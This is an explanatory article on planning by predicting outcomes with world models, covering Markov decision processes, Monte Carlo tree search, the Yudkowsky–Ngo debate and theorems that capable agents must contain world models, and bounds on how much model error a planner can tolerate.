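# Planning by Predicting Outcomes: When Accurate World Models Make Search Succeed

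## What it means to choose actions by predicting their outcomes

To plan by predicting outcomes, an agent (a person, a robot or a computer program) considers its available actions, works out what each would probably lead to, and takes the one with the best predicted result. Chess engines and route finders in cars work this way. Whatever the agent uses to make those predictions is its *world model*, or model for short. *Search* means generating candidate actions or plans, predicting their results and comparing them. The method can fail even when the model is good, and it can succeed with a fairly poor one.

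### Consequentialist choice

In an example from Arbital, an online reference work on the safety of advanced AI, people go to the airport because they predict that they will then be in Oxford tomorrow, not because they like airports. *Consequentialism* here means choosing a present action by reasoning back from a preferred future. It takes four abilities: predicting what different actions would lead to, ranking the outcomes, searching for actions that lead to highly ranked ones, and outputting those actions. Because predictions are uncertain, a ranking alone is usually not enough. To choose between a safe middling outcome and a gamble on a better one, the agent has to know how much better it is, so it needs to assign numbers to outcomes.

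In moral philosophy, "consequentialism" is the theory that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. An agent can choose consequentially in the cognitive sense without accepting that theory. A burglar who finds out when the owners are away is choosing consequentially. Someone who thinks promises bind whatever the results also does so when she works out which train will get her to the wedding she promised to attend. Some theorists argue that any sufficiently capable agent must choose this way, but the definition doesn't depend on that claim.

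Behaviour can also look planned when nobody planned it. Spiders' webs catch prey, but natural selection has no model of flies. A program that has learned the video game Pong may just repeat moves that won before. Arbital uses the term *pseudoconsequentialist* for such cases, which differ from planning in how they respond when the environment changes. Human genes did not adjust when people started using birth control, but an agent with a model that covered the change could have adjusted at once. Good results in a stable environment are therefore weak evidence that an agent is predicting anything.

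### A two-step decision, worked backwards

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook on learning from reward, describes a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office and has to monitor its battery level. The version below is simplified, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Battery | Action | What follows | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | The robot finds three cans | 3 |
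| High | Recharge | Nothing changes | 0 |
| Low | Search | Probability 0.6: three cans, battery still low | 3 |
| Low | Search | Probability 0.4: battery dies, someone rescues and charges the robot | −3 |
| Low | Recharge | Battery high | 0 |

The battery level is the *state*. The probabilities of moving from one state to another, given an action, are the *transition probabilities*, and the numbers in the last column are *rewards*. Together they make up a *Markov decision process*, provided that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier events. Sutton and Barto point out that this is a requirement on the state. If the chance of the battery dying also depended on its age, the state would have to include age.

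Suppose the battery is low and the robot has two steps left, so its *horizon* is two. Suppose also that the *discount rate* $\gamma$ is 0.9, meaning a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of the same reward now. The easy way to solve the problem is to start with the last step.

On the last step, a robot with a high battery should search, which is worth 3. A robot with a low battery can expect $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times (-3) = 0.6$ from searching and 0 from recharging, so it should search too, for 0.6. Now go back one step. The battery is low, and each action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

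- Search: $0.6 + 0.9 \times (0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 3) \approx 2.00$
- Recharge: $0 + 0.9 \times 3 = 2.70$

The robot should recharge, although recharging earns nothing immediately. With a horizon of one step, it would search instead. It would also search if $\gamma$ were below about 0.42, because the cans from the second step would then count too little to justify recharging first.

The same calculation works for any number of steps. Write $V_k(s)$ for the best total that the agent can expect from state $s$ with $k$ steps left, $r(s,a)$ for the expected reward of action $a$, and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ for the probability of landing in $s'$. Then

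$$V_k(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k-1}(s') \Big], \qquad V_0(s) = 0.$$

The *value function* $V$ gives the total future reward an agent can obtain from a state. In practice, agents nearly always have only an estimate of it. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. The calculation also produced a policy: recharge if the battery is low and two steps remain, otherwise search.

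### The model describes, the planner chooses

The table is the robot's model, and the backward calculation is its planner. Sutton and Barto define a model as anything an agent can use to predict how the environment will respond to its actions, and planning as any computation that takes a model and produces or improves a policy. An agent can have a model without having a planner. As they note, a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

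A world model can also exist without a planner. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey that has not been peer reviewed, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a weather emulator. They define a world model more narrowly than Sutton and Barto, whose model predicts the next reward along with the next state. In the survey's definition, the reward, discount rate and policy use the model's predictions but are not part of the model. This narrower definition is useful for diagnosis. If a robot predicted its battery perfectly but did badly because it counted crushed paper cups as cans, the fault would lie in how it evaluates outcomes.

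A model can be *exact*, meaning identical to the true rules, as in chess, or *learned*, meaning estimated from data and therefore imperfect. Models also differ in what they return. A *distribution model* lists every possible next state with its probability, while a *sample model* produces one possible next state at a time. Sample models are often much easier to build. For example, simulating the roll of a dozen dice takes a few lines of code, but working out the probability of every sum is harder and more error-prone.

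The best model usually depends on what the agent will do with it. A map leaves out nearly everything about a city but is still good for planning a route. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Acting with Reasoning*, calls a problem separable when one can first build the best model and then plan with it, and says that most control problems are not separable.

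In the robot example, the true probability of surviving a search on a low battery is 0.6. If the model's estimate is 0.3, the robot still makes the right choice and recharges. If the estimate is 0.7, the error is much smaller, but searching now looks slightly better than recharging (2.77 against 2.70). The robot therefore searches and gets 2.00 on average, so its *regret*, the shortfall against the best achievable result, is 0.70. The choice changes at an estimated probability of about 0.69, and any estimate below that leads to the right choice in this decision. A score for average accuracy would rank the second model higher, even though it leads to the worse choice.

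### Planning at the moment of decision, and planning beforehand

An agent can use a model at two different times, a distinction that Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) take from Sutton and Barto in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*. In *decision-time planning*, the agent consults the model while choosing an action, typically by searching a tree of possible continuations. In *background planning*, it uses the model beforehand to improve a stored value function or policy, then acts on that alone.

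Dyna-Q is a simple case of background planning. After every real step, it records what happened. It then picks a number of state–action pairs it has met before, uses its model to predict what follows from each, and updates its estimates of the actions' values as if the predicted outcomes had just happened. Sutton and Barto tried it on a maze with 47 states. Without planning, the program needed about 25 trips to reach near-optimal performance. With five simulated steps for every real one it needed about five trips, and with fifty it needed three. Without planning, the program learns only the last step before the goal from its first successful trip, and about one more step from each later trip. Simulated steps spread that knowledge backwards through the maze while the agent is still wandering near the start. This was an easy test because the maze was deterministic and the model was correct.

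Decision-time planning devotes all its computation to the agent's current state and commonly discards the results afterwards. This works well in chess, where a program may have minutes for a move and will probably never see the same position again, but much less well for a robot that has to react quickly to catch a ball. Background planning allows fast reactions, but any errors in the model end up in the policy, and the agent then acts on them without planning again. Many systems use both kinds of planning.

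### Replanning

A planner that has worked out a sequence of ten actions can take only the first, observe what happened, and plan again from there. This is *replanning*, which engineers call model predictive control.

Observing the world after every action lets a planner start its next plan from a correct state, or at least a more accurate one. Without these observations, errors build up. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* explains how this happens in dead reckoning, where a robot estimates its position purely from its own movements. Wheels slip and are never exactly the right size, so the errors accumulate and the estimate soon becomes useless. A planner that looks many steps ahead has the same problem. It produces a *rollout*, a sequence of states in which each prediction starts from the previous one, so later predictions build on earlier mistakes.

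Replanning doesn't repair the model, though. If the can-collecting robot's model gives a survival probability of 0.7, the robot will keep making the same bad choice in the same situation, however often it replans. Learning from the result helps in that case. Sutton and Barto note that optimistic errors tend to correct themselves, because the agent pursues the reward that the model predicts and finds that it isn't there. Replanning also can't undo what has already happened. If the battery has died in a place that no rescuer can reach, a correct view of the new state is of little use.

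### Monte Carlo tree search

Working backwards through every possibility is manageable for two steps but infeasible for long problems. Sutton and Barto calculate that with two actions and two possible rewards at each step, a tree of a thousand steps has $2^{2000}$ leaves. *Monte Carlo tree search* explores a small part of such a tree, chosen using random sampling. It needs only a sample model, but the model must be fast.

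The program keeps a partial tree with the current state at its root. For each action $a$ that it has tried in a state $s$, it stores the number of tries, $N(s,a)$, and the average total reward that followed, $Q(s,a)$. Then it repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. *Selection.* Starting from the root, it walks down the tree. In each state it picks the action with the largest value of
$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$
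where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state so far and $c$ is a constant. Actions with no tries yet go first.
2. *Expansion.* At the edge of the tree it adds a new state, one that an untried action leads to.
3. *Evaluation.* It estimates how good the new state is. In the basic version it plays on to the end with some quick rule, possibly a random one, and notes the total reward. AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, combined such playouts with values learned by a neural network.
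4. *Backing up.* It carries the result back along the path to the root, raising each count by one and updating each average.

When time runs out, the agent takes the root action with the highest average or the most visits. Choosing by visits is more cautious, since a high average may come from a few lucky tries. After the environment moves to its next state, the agent replans by searching again from there.

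The selection formula scores each action by adding two terms, and the program tries the action with the highest score. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions that have been tried less often. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $c$ is 1, and a state has had 100 visits. Action A has averaged 0.60 over 80 tries and action B 0.50 over 20. A scores $0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84$ and B scores $0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98$, so the program tries B even though its average is lower. If both averages stay the same, the program returns to A once B has had about 40 tries. With a larger $c$, it would try B more times before returning to A.

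The formula is an *upper confidence bound*, or UCB. It comes from work on bandit problems, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) applied it to trees under the name UCT. The paper showed that, when the horizon is finite or rewards are discounted, UCT is consistent, which means that with enough simulations it settles on the right answer. It also gave bounds on the sampling error. The guarantee covers only sampling, so if the model is wrong, more simulations bring the search closer to the action that is best according to the model, which may not be the best one in reality.

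Even with the model taken as given, Domshlak and Feldman argue in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is unlikely to be the best fit for an agent that has to make one decision at a time. This is plausible because bandit rules limit bad plays, which makes sense for a gambler who loses money on each one. In planning, a bad simulated move only uses computing time, and what matters is the quality of the action finally taken.

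### What success depends on

Four kinds of conditions determine whether this method produces good decisions. The model has to be accurate enough about the things that affect the choice, for as many steps as the planner looks ahead. The evaluation of outcomes has to be sound, especially where the search stops before the end and relies on an estimated value. Sutton and Barto say that with a perfect model and an imperfect value estimate, searching deeper usually gives better decisions, though there are exceptions, and that searching all the way to the end certainly does. The search has to be large enough to find the good plans. The environment also has to be suitable to some degree, which depends on whether the agent can observe the state it is in, whether the rules stay the same, and whether the agent can recover from a mistake.

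Several kinds of evidence bear on this, each with different weaknesses. Theorems hold for every problem that meets their assumptions, but a real problem may not meet them. In games such as chess and Go, the planner can be given the exact rules, so researchers can isolate the effects of search and evaluation. Experiments with learned models, including language models that predict the results of their own actions, introduce model error, and its effects are usually hard to separate from those of other factors. Researchers can partly separate them in simulation by varying the error and the amount of search independently. Records of human forecasting and planning are closest to the decisions people most care about, but researchers don't control the conditions.

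## Arguments and theorems that capable agents need a world model

Spiders' webs and Pong programs show that good results are possible without prediction. Some researchers argue that this is true only for a narrow range of problems, and that any agent able to solve enough different problems must have a world model and probably searches with it too. The informal version of this argument comes mostly from debates about advanced AI. Theorems establish a narrower claim with more certainty.

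### The informal argument

Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* treats tracing consequences across domains as a critical part of human intelligence. For example, a chess move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, and the prize money pays for a rental car that someone drives to the supermarket to get milk, though nobody learns that chain as a unit. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related prediction about machines in his published debate with Ngo, a researcher who disagrees with him about the dangers of advanced AI. He expects that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to put weights on features of outcomes and on possible courses of events, and to combine those weights when plans compete for limited resources.

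The reasoning behind such predictions has four steps:

1. A capable agent meets many problems that neither it nor the process that shaped it has met before.
2. A stored response only helps with problems for which the answer already exists.
3. In a new case, the agent therefore needs some way to tell what each action would lead to, which is a world model.
4. It also needs some way to find an action that leads somewhere good, which is search.

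Route finding shows why it is plausible that capable agents need a world model. A city with 10,000 junctions has about 100 million pairs of starting point and destination. A program could store the best first turn for every pair, but if a bridge closed, many entries would be wrong. The program couldn't tell which ones without working out the routes again. A program with a street map would delete the bridge from the map and search as before.

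John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, uses the term *general-purpose search* for a procedure that accepts any problem from a broad class and returns a plan. He expects trained systems to contain something like it, partly because one search procedure with a stock of rules of thumb about the environment takes up less room than a separate solution for every goal. The same rules can serve many different goals because those goals arise in the same environment.

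### Heuristics, viruses and the moon landing

The second step of the argument is the weakest, because there is a middle ground between stored answers and planning. A driver with neither a map nor a list of routes will still reach many places she has never visited if she always takes the road that points most nearly towards her destination. She will get stuck at rivers and dead ends, but a few more rules might get her past most of those. It's hard to say in advance how well a large collection of learned heuristics could work.

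Richard Ngo raises this kind of objection in the debate. He thinks that powerful abstractions become messier when applied to the real world, and he cites Yudkowsky's emphasis on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design. AI then became much more capable for a different reason, which was that companies trained larger networks on more computers. Yudkowsky replied that his argument was correct about self-improvement but that he had overlooked a different subject. Ngo answered that the argument had then relied on the unstated premise that nothing else would make the abstraction less relevant. The argument for search has the same gap. Even if search is the best way to solve a very wide range of problems, heuristics may make a system much more capable before it relies on search.

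They also disagreed about the evidence. Yudkowsky pointed to the Apollo programme, in which humans, shaped by evolution on the savanna, went to the moon. He thinks this worked because the pattern behind human planning is simple, and simple patterns generalise widely. Ngo wanted advance predictions from the theory. Yudkowsky predicted that someone who wants money will look for another way to earn it if a regulation blocks the first. Ngo found such cases too obvious to count for much, since people easily overestimate how well a theory fits what they already know.

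Yudkowsky said that there are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, humans and natural selection. Natural selection is a problem for the argument that capable agents need a world model, because it has solved a great many new problems without one. A virus, for example, makes a cell produce copies of it, and its descendants evolve ways past the immune system, but nothing in the virus predicts what an immune system will do.

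The best reply is that evolution finds its solutions through real trials, nearly all of which fail. A lineage of viruses can survive these failures because it has billions of members, but a space agency can't find a way to the moon by launching billions of random rockets. This reply narrows the claim to agents that must solve new problems in few real attempts. The argument is much stronger in that form, although heuristics that carry over from old problems to new ones remain a possible exception.

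### The agent-like structure problem

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about what counts as planning. Ngo mentioned people who follow a moral instinct without seeing it as a means to anything. Yudkowsky replied that such people merely fail to see the consequentialist structure in their own thinking. But if a useful rule counts as consequentialist whether or not anyone uses it to predict outcomes, the claim that capable agents are consequentialists is very hard to test.

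A more exact version of the question, the *agent-like structure problem*, is whether a system that steers the world towards certain outcomes across a wide range of situations must contain a model and a search procedure.

Capable behavior alone doesn't show that an agent predicts outcomes and compares them. For any planner with a finite number of possible inputs, there is a lookup table that gives the same output for each input without predicting or comparing anything. An argument that capable agents must plan this way therefore needs an extra condition, such as a limit on the system's size. A size limit would rule out most tables. Even in a small world with 20 states and five actions, someone could name any of $2^{100}$ different sets of state–action pairs as a target, and no physical table could have an entry for each. But a size limit wouldn't rule out a compact set of heuristics. Researchers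 can also look inside a system for signs of planning, as they have done with trained game-playing networks.

A proof that capable agents must plan by searching would have to show that their behaviour requires information about the environment, and then that they must use this information to search. The existing theorems mostly address the first step.

### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the best-known early attempt to show that capable agents need a world model in 1970. Their paper's title, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System," became a slogan. A regulator is anything that acts to keep a system's outcomes steady, as a thermostat does.

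Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that Conant and Ashby's proof supports much less than the slogan. Conant and Ashby consider a regulator that minimises *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the outcomes are. They show that, under several strong assumptions, such a regulator always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. They then interpret this mapping from states to actions as a model of the system.

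The mapping can be trivial, though. If opening a valve brings a boiler to the same pressure whatever state it was in, a regulator that always opens the valve minimises entropy and so counts as a model of the boiler, even though it responds to every state in the same way. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since a heating system that keeps a house at five degrees all winter makes the temperature perfectly predictable but leaves the house too cold.

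The theorem gets closer to its slogan if the regulator has to prepare for more than one task. In Wentworth's 2021 reworking, the regulator stores information from its observations before it learns which of many tasks it will face. If the tasks are varied enough, it has to keep everything its observations reveal about the system, because any part might matter. Richens and colleagues also get their result by requiring competence at many goals.

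### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues asked whether an agent can become generally competent without learning a world model. Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it perceives. Many successful systems since then have learned to act without an explicit model.

These theorems assume a Markov decision process without rewards, with a finite number of states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. They also assume that the agent observes the full state and doesn't choose its actions at random, and that it can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions, which excludes irreversible mistakes.

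Goals consist of subgoals. Each subgoal requires the agent to be in a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. Subgoals can form a sequence, and a goal can include alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. Depth differs from the number of steps, because "eventually" sets no time limit.

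For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable probability, where $\delta$ is the agent's *failure rate*. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose the can-collecting robot's battery dies in 40% of low-battery searches, and a full battery eventually runs low, so the robot keeps returning to that state. An experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can flash a green lamp and then complete ten low-battery searches in which the battery dies at most $k$ times, or flash a red lamp and then complete ten in which the battery dies more than $k$ times. The robot can't influence how often the battery dies, so it does best by choosing the likelier alternative,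 and the lamp reveals its choice.

The probability of at most three deaths is about 0.38, so when $k$ is 3, an optimal robot flashes red. The probability of at most four deaths is about 0.63, so when $k$ is 4, it flashes green. The experimenter raises $k$ from zero, sees the robot switch at 4, divides 4 by the ten searches and gets 0.4, the correct probability. A less competent robot may switch too early or too late. With $\delta = 0.5$, it could switch at 3, 4 or 5, so the estimate would be between 0.3 and 0.5. More searches give a more precise estimate. By repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome, the experimenter recovers a complete model of the environment without looking inside the agent.

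If $P$ is a true transition probability and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Ten searches correspond to a depth of 21, because the lamp counts as one subgoal and each search counts as two. The table gives the largest error the bound allows for a few cases.

| True probability $P$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Goal depth $n$ | Largest possible error |
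|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.015 |

An agent that fails often can still need an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 on goals of depth 1,000 needs about as accurate a model as one with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of depth 100. For a rare outcome with a probability of 0.01, the permitted error at depth 100 is larger than the probability, so a competent agent may treat the outcome as impossible, which could be serious if the outcome is a disaster.

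Even a failure rate of 0.9 is demanding, because the agent has to meet it on every goal and most real agents fail completely at something. If the agent ever chose an alternative that couldn't happen, its probability of success would be zero, which violates the condition for any $\delta$ below 1. For the same reason, the bound is zero when $P$ is exactly 0 or 1.

The proof needs only about $n$ bets for each transition, not all the goals of depth $n$. Richens and colleagues think this suggests that training on a few simple tasks could give a network enough knowledge of the world to handle many others. But the bets are unusual tasks, since each is in effect a question about a probability. An agent that is good at practical tasks may never need such precise answers. The can-collecting robot in the earlier example only had to know whether its chance of surviving a low-battery search was above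 or below about 0.69.

### One-step goals

Richens and colleagues also prove that agents whose goals concern only the next state need no such model. In a world where all actions have the same effects, every action is equally good for every one-step goal, so any pattern of choices is optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are. An observer who sees only the agent's choices therefore can't put any limits on those probabilities.

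Where actions differ, the agent still has to pick the one most likely to reach the target, so it must rank them correctly. It doesn't need to know how likely each outcome is until it has to weigh one sequence of events against another.

### A test with agents that break the assumptions

To test whether the method works on less perfect agents, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states, five actions and at most five possible results for each action. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then queried the agents using a simplified set of bets.

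The agents failed completely on some goals however much training they had, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities fairly well. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of training to 0.034 for agents with 10,000. For the agents with the most training, it fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, then stayed there up to depth 600. The remaining errors were probably in the agents' own beliefs, which further queries can't correct.

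These agents had explicit models from the start, since each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and planned with them. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour even when the agent's performance is uneven. It doesn't show the theorem's more surprising implication, that an agent trained without an explicit model would develop one.

### Relaxing the assumptions

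*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that chose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin would always get at least half the best achievable probability, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and a depth of 101, the largest possible error rises from about 0.075 to about 0.12.

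Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough for agents that don't randomise. A bet can compare two unbroken runs instead of counting how often an event happens in many tries. Suppose a robot would rather bet on its battery surviving one search than on it dying, but would rather bet on one death than on two survivals in a row. If the robot chooses optimally, the probability of death must be between 0.38 and 0.5. Longer runs narrow the range further.

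The argument can assume that an agent is competent on average instead of at every goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) gets its estimate by adding up the agent's probabilities of choosing one side across the whole series of bets. Low average regret then implies an approximate model. Average regret is also closer to how people measure real systems, which usually have an average score and some complete failures.

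Cifuentes proves that his bound still holds in the harder case of agents that can't observe the full state. He explains that this result is weaker than it sounds because the bets refer to hidden states and have no time limit. After the first action, an agent can do as well as possible by moving at random until it happens to have been in the right state often enough, and it might win without knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. He adds that a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

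Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, set a more natural target, a model of what the agent will observe next. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state.) They assume that the environment can be reset, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but rarely possible outside one. Resets let an experimenter recreate a history of observations and query the agent repeatedly from the same point. Under this assumption, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough set of goals must encode such a model. Approximate resets also suffice, and they greatly reduce the number of trials while adding only a small error.

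Another 2026 result gives up on certifying the whole model. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, study deterministic agents whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal. They prove that if such an agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, on which it does worse than that rate allows. So they examine one transition at a time, using goals for which the best achievable success depends only on that transition's probability. This suits tasks that hinge on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website, where an agent can be wrong about much else and still succeed. For each transition that passes, they prove that

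$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P).$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this bound gives about 0.037 when $n$ is 100, half the error that the original theorem allows. When $n$ is 1,000, it gives about 0.032, which is worse than the original 0.024, because the second term doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper. The certification algorithm is also hard to use in practice, because it checks whether the true transition probability is consistent with the agent's choices, and the user has to supply that probability.

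All these results concern an environment with fixed rules. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt shows that agents need a causal model if they have to adapt when the environment changes. This is a stronger condition, because an agent can predict two features that always change together without knowing which one causes the other. It needs to know that once something interferes with one of them.

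### Having a model and searching with it

In their paper, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy encodes a world model, but they state that the theorem doesn't establish that the agent uses the model to plan. Their conference poster, *General agents need world models*, shortens the result to "Agents = World models", which leaves out that qualification.

An experimenter could recover an accurate world model from the choices of an agent that only follows a lookup table. The environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With 100 bets on each, a table of 200,000 first moves would cover every bet. Another 400 entries could list which action to take in each state to reach each other state. An agent that followed this table would be optimal on every bet without ever comparing two predicted outcomes, although whoever filled in the table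 would have had to know the probabilities.

This agent would have no response to a goal outside its table, while a planner with the same information could work one out. So the case for search still depends on the informal argument that the range of possible goals is too wide for any store of responses or heuristics to cover. The theorems support the claim that a competent agent needs information about its environment, but they don't resolve the agent-like structure problem.

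The theorems show that an agent with certain abilities must have an accurate model, but an agent with an accurate model may still lack those abilities. It may be unable to search far enough, or its search may exploit mistakes in how it evaluates outcomes. Small errors in individual transitions can also compound over a plan. If a step succeeds with a probability of 0.5 and the model's estimate is 0.523, the error is within the original theorem's bound for $\delta = 0.1$ and a depth of 1,000. If a plan needs ten such steps to succeed in a row, the model's estimate of the plan's chance of success is more than 1.5 times the true value. Whether that leads to a bad decision depends on the other options and how the model misjudges them.

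## Theorems on how much model error a planner can tolerate

An agent whose model is slightly wrong about every transition may still choose well, or it may lose most of the reward it could have collected. The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration, limits this loss. Much of the later theory extends the lemma or tries to improve on it.

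### The simulation lemma

The lemma measures one-step error by the *L1 distance* between the true and predicted probabilities of the next state, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. If the can-collecting robot's battery survives a search with probability 0.6 and the model predicts 0.7, the difference is 0.1 for survival and 0.1 for death, so the L1 distance is 0.2. Half of that, 0.1, is the amount of probability the model puts on the wrong state.

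Suppose that the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action, that rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and that the model predicts rewards correctly. Take any fixed policy. Let $V(s)$ be its true value from state $s$ and $\hat V(s)$ its value according to the model, and let $p$ and $\hat p$ be the true and predicted probabilities of the next state. The immediate reward is the same in both values, so it cancels:

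$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big(p(s') - \hat p(s')\big) V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat p(s') \big(V(s') - \hat V(s')\big).$$

The first sum is the effect of the current step's error. The model puts at most $\varepsilon/2$ of the probability on the wrong states, and no two states can differ in value by more than $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is what an agent would get by earning the maximum reward forever. This part is therefore at most $\gamma\varepsilon R_{\max}/(2(1-\gamma))$. The second sum is the error carried back from later steps. If $D$ is the largest value error in any state, this part is at most $\gamma D$. Adding the two and solving for $D$ gives

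$$D \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ appears twice because each error can affect all the reward that comes after it, and the model makes a new error at every step. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the equivalent bound for a fixed horizon of $H$ steps, with no discounting and rewards of at most 1, is $\varepsilon H(H-1)/4$. Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples this bound.

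This bound applies to the value of one policy, but an agent that plans with the model has to choose between policies. The model may underestimate the best policy's value by up to $D$ and overestimate another's by up to $D$, so the agent could prefer the other policy even though it is worth up to $2D$ less. Acting optimally in the wrong model therefore loses at most $2D$ in value.

With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the model assigns half a percent of the probability to the wrong next states at each step. At a discount rate of 0.9, the loss is at most 0.9 out of a possible 10. At 0.99, it is at most 99 out of a possible 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

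### How pessimistic the bound is

Some of this pessimism comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr point out that the standard argument lets the model misplace another half percent of the probability at every step without limit. After 400 steps that would add up to 200%, which is impossible. They instead track how much of the probability the true and predicted futures still share. At least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$ of it remains after $t$ steps, which is 37% after 200 steps in this example. For exact rewards of at most 1, this gives

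$$D \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}.$$

Lobel and Parr construct a pair of problems that reaches the bound on the value error of a single policy, so no better bound is possible. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever in one problem, while in the other it has a small chance at each step of entering a state where it receives no further reward. The bound on the planning loss is again twice as large, but they don't prove that any planner could lose that much.

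Real losses can come fairly close, though. Suppose an agent has to choose between two machines, each of which earns 1 a day until it breaks down for good. Machine A never breaks down, while machine B has a just under 1% chance of breaking down each day. The model predicts a daily chance of 0.5% for A and just under 0.5% for B, so the agent chooses B. Both predictions are wrong by only half a percentage point.

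| Discount rate | Most the agent could earn | Largest loss, standard lemma | Largest loss, Lobel and Parr | Loss from choosing machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 66 | 50 |

The example depends on four unfavourable conditions at once: the breakdown is permanent, the same error recurs every day, the two errors point in opposite directions, and the options look almost equal. Most problems are less severe. If a breakdown cost only one day's earnings, choosing B would lose about 1 out of 100 instead of 50.

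Errors from limited data also tend to cancel, because some make a policy look better and others make it look worse. Theorists have proved that an agent can plan almost optimally with a model estimated from random samples, even with too few samples to estimate the transition probabilities accurately.

Model errors in states that the agent never reaches do not affect its estimate of its policy's value. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) proves a version of the lemma that weights the error at each state-action pair by how often the policy visits that pair.

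An error in value also lowers the agent's reward only if it changes the decision. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers an agent that simulates each candidate for $H$ steps and then evaluates the result, with total reward between 0 and 1. If the model misplaces at most half a percent of the probability per step, the errors over 20 steps can shift a candidate's value by at most 0.1. The agent is then certain to choose the best candidate if it leads the next best by more than 0.2 and the evaluation is exact. In general, this guarantee requires a lead of more than twice the maximum value error.

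### A single error in the wrong place

A model can also be exact almost everywhere and still be useless. In Jiang's example, an agent in a grid has to pass a row of obstacles to reach a reward. One of the obstacles is actually a gate, and running into any of the others ends the attempt. The model is correct except that it shows the gate as another obstacle. It's wrong about only one action in one state, but the agent doesn't know which, so it has to try the obstacles one by one, as it would without a model. Larger grids with more obstacles require more attempts.

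Requiring the model to be optimistic, so that it always predicts some way to the reward, does not prevent this. A model with a gate in the wrong place meets that requirement. When the agent tries the false gate, it finds an obstacle and corrects the model, which then has no gate.

Jiang solves this by requiring the model to stay optimistic no matter how many of its errors the agent has corrected. The agent can then plan with the model, carry out the plan and compare the actual reward with the predicted one. If the actual reward is too low, the plan must often pass through transitions that the model gets wrong, so repeating it collects data where the agent needs it. The number of real attempts depends on the number of errors and not on the size of the world. It also grows with the fourth power of the horizon, which Jiang says seems unreasonably high.

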